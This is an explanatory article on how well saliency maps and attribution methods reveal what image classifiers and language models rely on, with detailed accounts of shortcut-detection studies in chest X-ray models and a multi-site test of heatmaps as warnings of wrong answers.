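A random network has no orderly reasons for its outputs, so a good method's saliency maps should become disordered and give a clearly positive result. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none produced maps as disordered as they should have been.

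Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in maps, randomises the layers in the original order and treats the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because noise would have low similarity too. The test also reveals little about methods such as LIME and SHAP. As *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) observes, methods that use only the model's outputs are bound to respond when those outputs become meaningless. The test is most useful for catching methods that ignore the model, and it cannot show which of the remaining methods is most faithful.

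### Scoring maps by deletion and insertion

To compare the remaining methods, researchers usually use the deletion test. Suppose that an image has four patches and the model's confidence is 0.9. Removing them in the map's order lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion score is the area under the confidence curve, divided by the number of steps:

deletion score = (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.275

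Each number in the brackets is the average confidence at the start and end of a step. A low deletion score is good. The insertion test adds the patches back in the same order, and a high score is good. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.70.

Deletion scores favor some saliency methods over others. For the model that needs only one cloudy lung, an occlusion map gives both lungs zero, the same as the background, so they could come anywhere in the deletion order. Shapley values rank the lungs first, so the model's confidence collapses after two deletions. The Shapley map gets the better deletion score, even though the occlusion map correctly shows the effect of removing each region on its own.

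A worse problem, which affected the breast scan results, is that deletion creates unnatural inputs. The hole itself can even carry information. If someone greys out the heart exactly along its edge, the model can still see the heart's shape. Deleting the word "not" from a review may reverse its meaning, and deleting half the words leaves something that isn't a sentence. LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they also compute their maps by running the model on inputs with parts removed.

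One remedy is remove-and-retrain, in which researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and train a new classifier on the result, so that its training data also has missing pixels. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that accuracy fell steeply when researchers did this with its maps, which suggests that the maps had identified important information. But the new classifier may learn to use a cue that the original ignored, so the test shows which pixels are useful for the task, not necessarily which ones the original used. It also requires training a new classifier for every method and every amount of deletion.

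All of these checks are harder if the developer has a reason to deceive, because people can build models that produce misleading saliency maps while making almost the same predictions.

### Attribution in large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token of the answer has its own saliency map of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) studied how to evaluate these maps. Some researchers had begun removing words at random instead of in a fixed order, using each word's score as its chance of being kept. They then measured how well the remaining words preserved the model's prediction of the next token.

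Huang and Chan noticed that this rewards methods for giving every word a high score. On a text of ten words, a method with an average score of 0.8 keeps about eight, and a method with an average of 0.3 keeps about three. The first will preserve the prediction better, even if it ranks the words less well. They therefore raise each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. They repeat the comparison for different numbers of words, both with the model's attention weights recomputed for the damaged text and with the weights kept from the original.

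They used this to test their own new method, Grad-ELLM, on Llama and Mistral models with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. It multiplies each token's attention weight by its value vector and by the gradient, both of which a plain attention map leaves out. Grad-ELLM did well at finding words whose removal changed the prediction. But when they tested which words were enough to preserve the prediction, no method was best overall. A method can do well on one test and poorly on the other because words can be enough for a prediction without being necessary, just as either of the two lungs can be enough for a diagnosis.

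Other researchers directly train the explanation to pass the test, instead of looking for a general-purpose score. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a language model's internal components, such as its attention heads, by how much they matter for a task. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep and largely replaces the activity of the others with their activity on a different input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model is more likely to give its original answer. Unlike a grey square, the replacements come from a real input, but the mixture of two inputs may still be unusual for the model.

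On a public benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is an area under a curve, like an insertion score, but it can exceed 1 because a partial model sometimes favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Arora and colleagues think this makes the measure flawed, so they add a second one that gives more credit to small sets of components. They also argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, because it learns only a ranking and not a complete set of scores. More importantly, Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended choosing a precise task and optimising for it, as the method does.

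This is good evidence that attribution improves when researchers decide in advance what it is for. But it doesn't yet give doctors a better heatmap. The method learns one ranking from many examples of a task, so it doesn't explain a single answer. A radiologist also has no way to judge whether a particular attention head is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia.

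## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

Developers have used explanations to find unsuspected shortcuts, including in models that read chest X-rays. A developer or auditor can do this more easily than a doctor with one patient, because they can look at thousands of cases and run follow-up tests. In controlled tests, however, heatmaps helped mainly with visible shortcuts the checker already suspected. The heatmaps also often highlighted a suspicious mark that the model hardly used.

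### Shortcuts that developers found

Researchers often call models that rely on shortcuts "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. The researchers explained both models' answers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed, so that the pixel scores add up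 to the output.

When the network recognised a horse, its map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier became much less likely to label the picture "horse", but the change had almost no effect on the network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

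Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps across a whole class. A person only has to look at a few maps from each group. For horses, it found four groups: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

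SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software fills in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers.

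Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet. As in the earlier work, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. Those without it came from ChestX-ray14, and the 408 with it from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

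When DeGrave and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the effect of the letters, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first patient's odds more than the letters did, and only four raised the second patient's odds more.

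Testing on outside data showed that something was wrong, and the maps helped the researchers find out what. The maps can also help find shortcuts that an outside test misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in the Spanish data too, so positioning probably accounted for some of the performance the models kept on that data. They concluded that only a minority of the models' original performance came from real signs of disease. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research.

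In both studies, the maps led the researchers to suspect that the model relied on the wrong cue, and they confirmed this by altering the images. The second step is essential because a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag, as later experiments showed.

### Tests with planted faults

It is impossible to tell from published discoveries how often explanations miss a shortcut, because nobody reports the shortcuts they failed to find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted faults deliberately. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that always showed birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still gave the matching answer 97% of the time. They tried 15 saliency methods on this network, and the maps did emphasise the background.

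People learned less from these maps than one might hope. In a second experiment, 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw each model's answers and maps, then rated whether it was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model recognised each breed by the image background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees.

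| Saliency method | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants said the background model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some of them still recommended it. They were more firmly against recommending models with other faults, such as one trained on random labels, but mainly because those models gave obviously wrong answers. A model that relies on a shortcut gives right answers as long as the shortcut holds, so its maps may be the only warning. The study had no group that saw the models without maps, so it doesn't show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

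Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, went on to test whether it matters if the person checking a model already suspects the shortcut. In one task, models estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers planted one of three cues in the training images of children before puberty: a hospital tag ("MGH"), a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had not classified as pre-puberty and measured how often the classification changed to pre-puberty. They counted a model as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

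They then scored the maps for visual similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. They regarded scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. When the model relied on tags and the X-ray had one, maps from the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21, so even an auditor who suspected the blur would have had trouble finding it.

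An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not reveal the flaw in that case, but their figures are less clear. On X-rays without tags, the flawed and sound models' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such comparisons and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. But an auditor with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and would see only an ordinary-looking map of a hand.

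This also helps explain why explanations revealed the horse tag, which nobody had suspected either. The tag was easy to see, always in the same place, and present in a fifth of the pictures being explained. An auditor who explains enough images of the right class has a fair chance of finding a shortcut like that.

In the last part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw the training images that had most influenced an answer, and others saw scores from a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's answer is to a certain concept, such as a hospital tag, using images an auditor has collected that contain it. The table shows the median ratings.

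| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, sound model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. When warned, only the TCAV group did, and TCAV can only test for a concept someone has thought of. Still, people who saw heatmaps rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they were warned, while people without explanations did not rate it lower. But their rating of 3 is in the middle of the scale, and a company might well go ahead with a model its testers were unsure about.

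### False alarms

The maps also highlighted shortcuts that a model did not use. When Adebayo and colleagues put tags on X-rays and explained the sound model's answers, the similarity between the maps and the ideal map of the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61. On dog pictures, the similarity was as high as 0.81. An auditor who saw such a map could easily reject a sound model.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recreated the horse tag case under controlled conditions. They used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and trained the same kind of network in three ways. For the first, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. For the second, they put it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third network never saw a watermark in training.

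Each network's score is the chance that it rates a random dog picture as more likely to be a dog than a random cat picture. The first network scored 0.92 when the watermark still went with dogs, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals, so the network had clearly learned to rely on the watermark. The second network scored 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks.

On all three networks' maps, with five saliency methods, the watermarked area received about twice as much importance per pixel as the picture's average. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark should have been much brighter on the first network's maps, but whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation between the first two networks. The watermark was brightest for the network that had never seen one. Clark and colleagues concluded that the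 maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in a picture. They also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked exactly the same, but three of the methods now mostly gave the watermark less importance than before.

Some of the maps that highlight watermarks may be accurate. A network that has never seen a watermark may well react to one, and the third network did slightly worse on pictures that had them. The experiment also used only one type of network and ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. The horse study provides some evidence that maps show more than what stands out in a picture, since two models produced very different maps of the same one. But these points don't easily explain the result for the second network, whose performance hardly depended on the watermark even though anyone looking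 at its maps would have thought it did.

### Where and what

As with Rudin's husky, a saliency map can't show which property of a bright area mattered. Suppose one X-ray model detects pneumonia from cloudy lung tissue, while another relies on the graininess of images from the portable scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. If the grain is easiest to detect in the lungs, both models' maps will be brightest there. An occlusion test can't distinguish the models either, because covering the lungs hides both the cloudiness and the grain. Adding grain to an image of a healthy lung would distinguish them. The first model's prediction should stay the same, while the second model's estimated probability of pneumonia should rise.

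Something similar has happened with real data. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a COVID-19 classifier by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important. But the classifier's results differed between internal and external data, which suggested that the dataset was biased.

Some shortcuts, like the sepia tint of the "retro" photographs, have no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of chest X-rays using models that each detect one kind of cue. In one collection, COVIDx, X-rays with and without COVID-19 differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, which medical professionals had put together, did not have this problem. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of their animal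 pictures and brightened half of their vehicle pictures. A network trained on them scored 0.97 when brightness was linked to the class and 0.64 when it was not.

The same limit applies to models that use tabular data instead of images. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) recall a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, when they are actually at higher risk, because those in the training data had received better care and done better. An explanation that only listed asthma as an important factor would have reassured a doctor, since asthma is important. The doctor would also need to know that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk.

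An auditor can find out what a model responds to by changing one property at a time. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network to alter X-rays without COVID-19 so that they resembled those with it, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is medically sensible, but it also added and removed side markers. The classifiers usually changed their answers to match the altered images. The altered images show a person what changed as well as where. However, the second network can alter anything that differs between the two sets of images, so each change needs a separate test to show that the classifier relies on it.

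### Looking for shortcuts without a heatmap

Auditors can also search for a shortcut without guessing what it is, by removing the evidence that a model is supposed to use. If the model does just as well without that evidence, it must be using something else. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in medical recordings of speech, cites two examples. Some COVID-19 classifiers did equally well when researchers covered the lungs in the X-rays. Another classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of a set of recordings. The second result shows that the recordings contain a shortcut, though a model given the speech as well might not use it.

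The same kind of test works on current vision-language models. It showed, without a heatmap, that LLaVA-RAD barely used the X-ray, which is a more basic fault than relying on a tag in the corner of an image. Most research on finding shortcuts with saliency maps still concerns smaller image classifiers, although *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues that found shortcuts in models trained without labels.

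Removing the right evidence will not catch the model that detects scanner grain in the lungs, because covering the lungs also hides the grain. It will also miss some models that combine real signs of disease with a shortcut. Developers can find some of these problems by examining the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends this and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

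### Training for the right reasons

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train the model not to use it. Ross and colleagues proposed doing this through the explanation itself. An expert marks the parts of each training input that should not matter, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Their version adds a second term:

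loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ × Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here xₙ_d is part d of input n, such as one pixel, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k. Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The term with the derivative, which is the gradient of the log probabilities, penalizes large gradients only in the marked areas. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

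One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, roughly what the same network achieved on digits without squares. On another small task, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training step included some marked examples.

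The penalty works only if somebody knows which inputs to mark. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggested training a series of models, each penalised for using the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then choose the model whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second model had already stopped relying on the grey square. This is a promising way to look for unsuspected shortcuts, but the expert must still be able to tell from the explanations which model relies on the right inputs.

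A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a model could be insensitive to slight changes in a hospital's marking and still change its answer when the marking disappears. The penalty also can't train a model to use cloudiness in the lungs but ignore grain in the same place, because the expert marks only regions of the image.

A newer method, RR-ClArC, penalises what the model detects instead of where. Developers collect images with and without the unwanted cue and find the direction v in which the model's internal values differ between the two groups. If a stands for those values, the penalty is the square of the gradient of the output with respect to a, multiplied by v:

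penalty = (∇ₐf · v)²

In principle, this can handle a cue such as grain, which has no particular location. But it depends on finding the right direction, and a poor choice may leave the shortcut in place or suppress useful information.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared RR-ClArC and two other repairs based on explanations with two that do not use them, under conditions realistic for medicine, with little data and very strong shortcuts. The repairs based on explanations generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It alters each training image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only a watermark is different, the altered image goes into the training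 data with its original label. Because experiments can use an unbiased model in place of the expert, good results don't necessarily show that busy doctors could make these judgments.

The other four methods require identifying which training images contain the shortcut. Labelling them by hand is often impractical, and Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy, the tool that had exposed the horse tag, worked poorly when the cues were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. A developer also needs those few images to test whether a repair has worked. If nearly every X-ray with a hospital's marking shows pneumonia, the test can include only a handful of marked X-rays from healthy patients, and the repaired model's score on so few may depend largely on luck.

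## Can a heatmap show that a particular answer is wrong?

A doctor with one patient needs to know whether this particular answer is probably wrong. Researchers call this problem failure detection. It differs from finding a faulty model, because a sound model still makes mistakes and a model that relies on a shortcut is often right. Failure detection requires a warning sign that people can see without knowing the right answer, and that is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. A heatmap that highlights an odd place is not a warning if heatmaps for correct answers highlight odd places just as often.

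### Heatmaps that miss the disease

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford. Other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, marked the most representative point of each. The researchers took the brightest pixel of each heatmap as its point and calculated the hit rate, the share of points that fell inside the outlines.

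Grad-CAM did best overall, on a network with CheXNet's 121-layer design, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%, and was generally larger for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. When the researchers measured overlap with the outlines instead, Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the team suspected the coarseness of the maps contributed to the gap. The maps have 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 140 by 140 pixels, which makes it hard to pinpoint a small lesion. Saporta and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap was due to the saliency methods and how much to the networks.

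Pranav Rajpurkar, who led this study and the earlier one on CheXNet, told the press that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". He is probably right, but the hit rates do not test this directly, because the researchers calculated them only on X-rays where the model had correctly reported the finding. The model was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, yet the heatmap's brightest point missed the device in 64% of these X-rays. A doctor who rejected an answer whenever the heatmap missed would have rejected nearly two thirds of these correct answers.

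The same thing happens with brain tumours. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a classifier that correctly identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours, although Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the tumour less than 13% of the time. A doctor who questioned every answer with a misplaced heatmap would question at least 87% of the answers, when fewer than 6% were wrong.

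Wrong answers can also come with sensible heatmaps. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* to hospitals that inspect heatmaps before buying a system. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who invented Grad-CAM, presented something similar as a merit, reporting in *Grad-CAM* that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". As with the mislabelled guitar, such explanations help a developer more than a doctor.

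### Confidence as a warning sign

The model's confidence is an alternative to any check based on heatmaps, and it takes little computation. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities, and the simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen answer. A hospital can send the answers with the lowest confidence to a second reader without computing any explanation.

Researchers have proposed many confidence measures more elaborate than the classifier's simple probability, with little improvement. Bernhardt and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence measures on six collections of medical images and found that none of the advanced ones consistently beat the simple probability. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion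 about image classifiers in general. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tried adding a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of known examples, but confidence alone did as well or better. That experiment used only images of the kind the classifier had trained on, where confidence should work best.

A model's confidence is hard to beat as a way to detect wrong answers, but it is not very good, because it misses silent failures, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) removed the least confident answers one at a time and averaged the error rate of those that remained. For a chest X-ray classifier, the average was 15.3% on data like its training data and 23.1% on data from new sites. They concluded that no measure they tried could reliably prevent silent failures. Calibrating the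 probabilities does not solve this. Even if exactly 90% of the answers given a probability of 90% are right, that probability doesn't help anyone pick out the 10% that are wrong.

Information inside a model, beyond its confidence, may help identify wrong answers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence is a single number, so an unusual image can change a network's internal values considerably without changing its confidence. Their detector checks whether those values are typical of the class the network chose. It matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unfamiliar images, with the largest gains where confidence performed worst. The biggest improvements came on everyday photographs, so hospitals can't assume the same gains on X-rays. But the result does show that another signal can improve on confidence, and a heatmap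 might have supplied one.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap can show that an answer is wrong, using data from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They used two classifiers, a convolutional network with CheXNet's design and a vision transformer. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. The main analysis covered positive calls, in which the model reports that a finding is present.

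The heatmaps were again worse than radiologists at locating disease. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM heatmaps had a hit rate of 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, while radiologists had a hit rate of 88.8%. The convolutional network's hit rate also varied widely. It was 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5% for pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi.

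A hit rate is no use as a warning sign for a new patient, because nobody has outlined the disease yet, and in a false positive there is no disease to outline. Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured something that needs only an outline of the chest, which a program can draw automatically. They call it anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

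If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, the enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image scores 1, and one concentrated on a marking in the corner scores close to 0. Hospitals frame the chest differently, and without the division a tightly cropped X-ray would score higher just because the chest fills more of the image.

For confidence, they used the distance between the model's probability p and the threshold t above which it reports the finding:

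confidence = | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t)) |

With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.25 gives a confidence of 0.29 and a probability of 0.5 gives 1.39.

To compare the two signals, they calculated a failure-detection score for each, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct decisions have confidences of 3 and 1, and two wrong decisions have confidences of 2 and 0.5. The correct decision has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that wrong decisions tend to have higher values than correct ones.

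| Model and site | Confidence | Enrichment (Grad-CAM) | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional network, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional network, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, training hospital | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
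| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was nearly useless for identifying wrong calls, except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there confidence was better. That network's typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong calls, and fewer than 3% of its calls scored below 1. Its heatmaps were hardly ever bright outside the chest, which is the fault a doctor would hope to notice. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were much more diffuse, so the researchers also tried LIME and SHAP on it. Enrichment from those maps scored between 0.470 and 0.544.

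A weak signal can still be useful if it improves a stronger one, and the last column of the table shows whether enrichment does. Using half of the training hospital's test patients, the researchers fitted a formula that combined the model's confidence with how closely its answers agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image. They then fitted a second formula that also used enrichment. The second was never better by more than 0.005, and the margins of error rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

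### Sorting the calls in Hanoi

The convolutional network made 1,160 positive calls on the X-rays from Hanoi, and 656 of them (56.6%) were false alarms. Suppose the hospital has time to act immediately on only half of the calls and sets the rest aside for a second look.

| Which 580 calls the hospital keeps | False alarms among them | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | about 328 | 56.6% |
| The half with the highest enrichment | about 292 | 50.3% |
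| The half with the highest confidence | about 244 | 42.1% |

Sorting by confidence removes about 84 more false alarms than picking at random, and sorting by heatmap removes about 36 more. Roughly 71% of the calls that the hospital sets aside when it sorts by confidence are wrong, so they are worth checking again. About 168 of them are correct, so the hospital could not simply discard them.

This was the study's most favourable case for heatmaps. At the training hospital, false alarms made up 64.8% of the half of the same network's calls with the highest enrichment, slightly more than the 63.6% in the full set. Sorting by confidence instead lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 percentage points for both models at all three sites.

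### Why the heatmap's meaning reversed

Adding enrichment to the formula made it worse in Hanoi, although enrichment alone was informative there. This happened because the formula came from the training hospital, where, after accounting for confidence, more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to go with wrong answers. The formula therefore counted concentration against an answer, but in Hanoi concentrated heatmaps went with right answers. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same way, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

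When the researchers refitted the formula with labelled cases from Hanoi, concentration counted in an answer's favour. But the score was only 0.009 higher than that of a refitted formula without enrichment, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital would have needed its own labelled X-rays to learn whether concentration counted for or against an answer, and would have gained almost nothing by doing so.

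Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings at each site. When they looked at one finding at a time, enrichment was barely better than chance at either site, with median scores of 0.51 and 0.53. Infiltration, a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, may show how the mix matters. Infiltration calls had some of the least concentrated heatmaps at both sites. About 18% of the training hospital's test X-rays had this label, compared with 2% in Hanoi. The network made 195 infiltration calls in Hanoi, where only 58 X-rays showed the finding, so at least 137 of the calls were wrong. Diffuse heatmaps were therefore linked to errors in Hanoi partly because infiltration calls tended to have diffuse heatmaps and were mostly wrong. A doctor who can already see that the network's answer is "infiltration" learns nothing more from the diffuse heatmap.

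### The map and the score contain the same evidence

In many convolutional networks, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat a bright heatmap as confirmation of the answer. Let Aₖ(u) be the value at position u of grid k in the last convolutional layer, one of the grids that Grad-CAM also uses, and let N be the number of positions. The network averages each grid over all positions, multiplies the average by a learned weight wₖ, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

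score = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

The class activation map uses the same grids and the same weights but skips the averaging, so that it has a value at each position:

M(u) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u)

Now take the average of the map over all positions. The order in which one adds up the terms makes no difference, so the weights can move outside the sum over positions:

(1/N) Σᵤ M(u) = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u) = score − b

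The score is the map's average plus a constant that is the same for every patient. Suppose a map has four positions, with values of 6, 2, 0 and 0, and the constant is −1. The average is 2, so the score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If the values were 0, 0, 2 and 6 instead, the bright area would be at the opposite end of the image, but the probability would still be 73%.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps and gave a version of this equation with the constant set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that, for networks of this type, Grad-CAM produces the same map at a different scale and without the negative values. The equation therefore applies to CheXNet's heatmaps. It also applies to those of the convolutional network in the three-site study, before Grad-CAM removes the negative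 values.

A network cannot produce a high score for pneumonia without high values somewhere on the heatmap, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The map's overall strength is therefore another form of the score, and a doctor who sees "pneumonia, 90%" beside a bright heatmap might mistake that brightness for additional evidence.

Despite the equation, the location of the bright area could have been a useful clue, because the score does not determine it. In the study, enrichment and confidence were almost uncorrelated among positive calls, so enrichment could have added new information. It failed because the evidence behind a confident false positive usually lay in the chest, just like the evidence behind a correct call. The equation does not apply to the transformer, which does not average over positions in this way, but the transformer's heatmaps were no better at revealing errors.

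### Limits of the three-site study

Enrichment is a crude summary of a heatmap. It distinguishes the chest from the corner of the film but not the left lung from the right, so a heatmap that highlights the healthy lung would score well even if the pneumonia is in the other lung. Other features of a heatmap might do better, including disagreement between saliency methods, which was large. The researchers mention this feature but did not test it, and they did not try saliency methods designed for transformers.

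The study also had no human readers, so it can't rule out that a radiologist, who sees the X-ray as well as the heatmap, could recognise that a bright area inside the chest is only the shadow of a rib. It does show that checking whether the heatmap is roughly in the right part of the body would not have caught these models' errors. A hurried reader or an automatic monitor could do little more than that check.

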